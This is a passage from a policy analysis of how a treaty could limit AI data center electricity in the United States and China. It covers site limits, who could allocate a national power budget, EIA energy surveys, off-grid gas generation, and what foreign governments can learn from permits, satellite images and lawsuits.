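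Companies could also respond by linking smaller sites. Once finished, the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would draw about 2.7 gigawatts, including cooling and losses. Microsoft could replace it with 28 sites of 100 megawatts and lose little training speed if it had enough dedicated fiber between them. A developer without its own fiber would have to lay some, rent it or train less efficiently. A site limit would therefore give Microsoft and Google, which already have such networks, an advantage over newer competitors.

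A site limit that counted all sites with the same owner as one would still miss sites that one company rents from different owners. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of both New Carlisle, a joint project with Amazon, and SpaceXAI's older Colossus 1. Under such a limit, Anthropic could rent a smaller site from each of Amazon and SpaceXAI and combine the two.

### Who could divide a national power budget

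No federal body allocates AI electricity among companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, no legally binding energy standards apply explicitly to the operation of private data centers. Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, so it could probably pass a law that set a national total and created an agency to divide it among companies. If a formal treaty set the budget, two thirds of the Senate would also have to approve the treaty.

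The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales and transmission between states. In June it ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for data centers and other large users (Department of Energy, 2026). The order aimed to connect data centers faster and share the costs more fairly, which is nearly the opposite of capping their electricity use.

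FERC was also careful not to exceed its authority. It issued six separate orders instead of a national rule, which should make them harder for states to challenge, according to the American Action Forum's *FERC data center orders accelerate grid connection*. In earlier cases it had rejected some arrangements for large users, partly because it concluded that they exceeded its jurisdiction, according to the Troutman Energy Report. The six regions covered by the orders exclude the main Texas grid, which serves Abilene, and much of the Southeast, including Atlanta.

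States control retail electricity sales and decide, with local governments, where companies may build. New York's executive order shows that a state can hold back large data centers without federal action. In Texas, large users had pending requests for 438 gigawatts of grid connections when the state approved its first process for handling them, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. Most of these projects cannot be real, since the whole country generates about 500 gigawatts on average.

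Many states and utilities now use special tariffs for large customers to screen out speculative projects. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci 2026) reports that public opposition, shifting state policies and the way utilities make their profits have complicated the effort. Utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so they usually give up income when they refuse a data center, which they would regularly have to do under a federal budget.

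The closest thing to an enforcement tool is a registry proposed in July by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states. It would list large users whose power PJM could cut during shortages (Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). FERC has since approved a requirement that utilities report users of 50 megawatts or more to a registry, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

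The Department of Energy has also asked for a way to continuously track whether each project in PJM starts operating, shrinks, falls behind schedule or gets canceled, so that the right customers pay for new power plants (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). A treaty agency could use the same records to see a country's AI capacity several years ahead, but PJM covers only part of the United States.

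### Sharing a fixed total among competitors

The five largest American campuses that Epoch AI expects by 2028 would exceed a 10-gigawatt budget by themselves. Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI would each have one, and Amazon and Anthropic would share the fifth. Together, the five would have 9.1 gigawatts of computing equipment and would draw between 11 and 13 gigawatts with cooling and losses. They would leave no power for any other AI data center in the country, so the rest would have to close.

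The companies could not divide the national electricity budget among themselves, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from dividing up a market. Congress would have to authorize an agency to divide it. The sulfur dioxide program of 1990 is a partial precedent. Congress capped emissions from power plants and gave the plants tradable allowances. Most allowances went to existing plants, based on the fuel they had burned in the 1980s.

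Past use would be a much less stable basis for AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI counted 0.3 gigawatts in operation at Abilene. By November the figure was 0.8, so OpenAI's quota for that campus could be nearly three times as large if the agency chose November instead of April. Companies that expected a budget would also hurry to finish buildings before the reference date.

The agency would then have to decide whether a quota belonged to the owner or the user. If owners held the quotas, Anthropic's supply would depend partly on SpaceXAI, which develops competing models. If users held them, Amazon could own a campus it had no right to run after its tenant left. Trading would ease both problems, but as with an auction, the richest company could end up with most of the budget. A cap on each company's share could prevent that if the agency could trace who was using rented chips.

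A national budget would also be hard to administer, because the US government would have to ration computing power that it mostly does not own among companies that can afford to challenge every decision in court. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* reports that industry owned about 80% of the computing power in its dataset by 2025, up from 40% in 2019.

### What the government knows about current use

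A budget also needs a starting figure, and the United States does not have a measured one. The best-known estimates come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) calculates electricity use from equipment shipments and models of how much each device and cooling system needs, and projects that American data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030. That figure and China's official forecast add up to far more than the IEA's latest projection of about 1,000 terawatt-hours for the whole world, so American negotiators could also use a high forecast to ask for a generous budget.

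Estimates for AI alone are no better. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that American AI data centers used about five gigawatts. Two months later, it put the worldwide capacity of AI data centers in late 2025 at about 30 gigawatts. The United States had 75% of the computing power in its supercomputer data, which would put American capacity above 22 gigawatts. Capacity is always higher than use, but a fourfold difference suggests that the methods differ too.

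In 1976, Congress created the office that became the Energy Information Administration (EIA), according to *Information is Power* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). In March 2026, the EIA started three voluntary pilot studies of data centers' energy use, with online surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each for data on at least one data center. A company with 20 sites in Virginia could therefore report on only one, or on none.

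EIA Administrator Tristan Abbey told Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that the agency would finish another round of pilots in at least three more states by September 30, and then develop a mandatory national survey. The pilot questions covered yearly electricity use, cooling, servers and on-site generation, although no site had to answer all of them.

On November 27, the EIA proposed an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872). According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover every data center designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment and collect about 1,400 responses a year, each taking the operator just under nine hours. The EIA is accepting comments until January 26 and plans to run the survey in 2027, with data for the year before. The form still needs approval from the White House budget office, and the notice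 does not say whether operators would have to respond.

Parts of the proposal would suit a treaty. The one-megawatt threshold is low enough to include sites that satellites miss. 商傳媒 explains that a campus of several buildings that share power and cooling also has to report. Sharing a power supply is a more practical test than the Sanders bill's "otherwise connected," because an inspector can follow the cables. The same outlet reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would add computing sites to Form 861, a survey utilities already complete. The EIA could then check the two surveys against each other.

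In other respects the survey falls far short of what a rival would need. Yearly data would be too slow to catch a training run. Voltgrid News found no list of questions in the notice, so it is unclear whether operators would report AI separately. The EIA would publish only combined figures under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. Congress would probably have to create another reporting duty before the government could show any site's numbers to Chinese inspectors.

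The EIA has reason to move slowly. In 2024 it used emergency authority to start a survey of cryptocurrency miners. The survey stopped after two mining companies sued, claiming that it was rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters. AI companies have far more money for lawyers than cryptocurrency miners. If the United States had already signed a budget, a similar lawsuit could interrupt the count, and China would have to decide whether to treat the gap as a legal delay or as cheating.

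### Power that bypasses the utility

Government policy is also moving some electricity beyond the utilities' meters. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* of March 2026, President Trump called on leading AI and cloud companies to "build, bring, or buy" all the power their data centers need, so that other customers' bills don't rise. A company can meet the pledge by paying for a new power plant elsewhere, whose electricity still arrives through the utility's meter, or by building one on site, which bypasses the meter.

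OpenAI's Abilene campus was to start on its own gas generation and connect to the grid as it grew. The largest of the giant data centers proposed in the first half of 2026 would be entirely off the grid, according to the Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). A budget that relied on utility meters would miss all the electricity used at these largest sites.

In another part of the pledge, companies agreed to negotiate separate rates and to pay for the power and infrastructure built for them whether they use it or not. This would help with counting, because such contracts have to specify an amount of capacity, which a capacity-based budget would count. But the contracts are often confidential, and landowners and public officials regularly have to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026),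 from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

### What a foreign government can find out by itself

On-site gas plants leave public records even when no utility meters them. American data centers normally need air quality permits for their generators, and many local governments put the documents online, where Chinese officials could read them. A permit can give the number and capacity of the generators, the owner, the address and the layout of the buildings.

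Epoch AI found Amazon's sites in Mississippi by starting with a New York Times report, then searching satellite images of one county for cleared land and matching the buildings to those at an Amazon data center in Indiana. A tax agreement gave details of a Crusoe project in Texas, and Elon Musk has posted about the Colossus sites. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

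Lawsuits also reveal information that companies would not volunteer. WIRED's *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use* reported that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI, alleging that the company ran gas turbines in Mississippi without a permit. A foreign government could learn of the turbines from the complaint, even if the NAACP lost the case.

Public evidence has also improved quickly. Epoch AI estimated on December 3 that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a range of 30% to 79%, compared with the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten had reported. Permits are scarcer in many other countries, and Chinese operators often put their substations inside plain buildings, so the same methods reveal less about China.

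Outsiders can miss or misjudge data centers in the United States too. Epoch AI has trouble finding sites below 100 megawatts, and a limit on each site would push new construction into that range. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Plans also change after companies file them. In 2025, Epoch AI expected the Wisconsin campus to need 3.3 gigawatts, but it now estimates about 2.7. Outsiders often cannot tell who is renting a site, and permits never show what the chips are used for.

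This openness also depends on American law and habit, which no treaty protects. A government could hide a project by putting it on a military base and classifying the paperwork. China might therefore ask the United States to promise to keep the permits public. The United States can learn much less from Chinese records, so it would have to ask for inspections.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
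| Site limit: what it would restrict at once | A few new campuses, such as those in Ulanqab | Nearly all of the largest AI campuses |
| Site limit: easiest way around it | Neighboring halls and state-built links between cities | Smaller sites joined by companies' own fiber |
| National power budget: who would divide it | The NDRC, through quotas for provinces | An agency that Congress would have to create |
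| National power budget: what meters would miss | Electricity from private wind and solar lines | Electricity from on-site gas plants |
| Evidence available abroad | Satellite images and official figures that outsiders can't check | Satellite images, permits, company documents, press reports and lawsuits |
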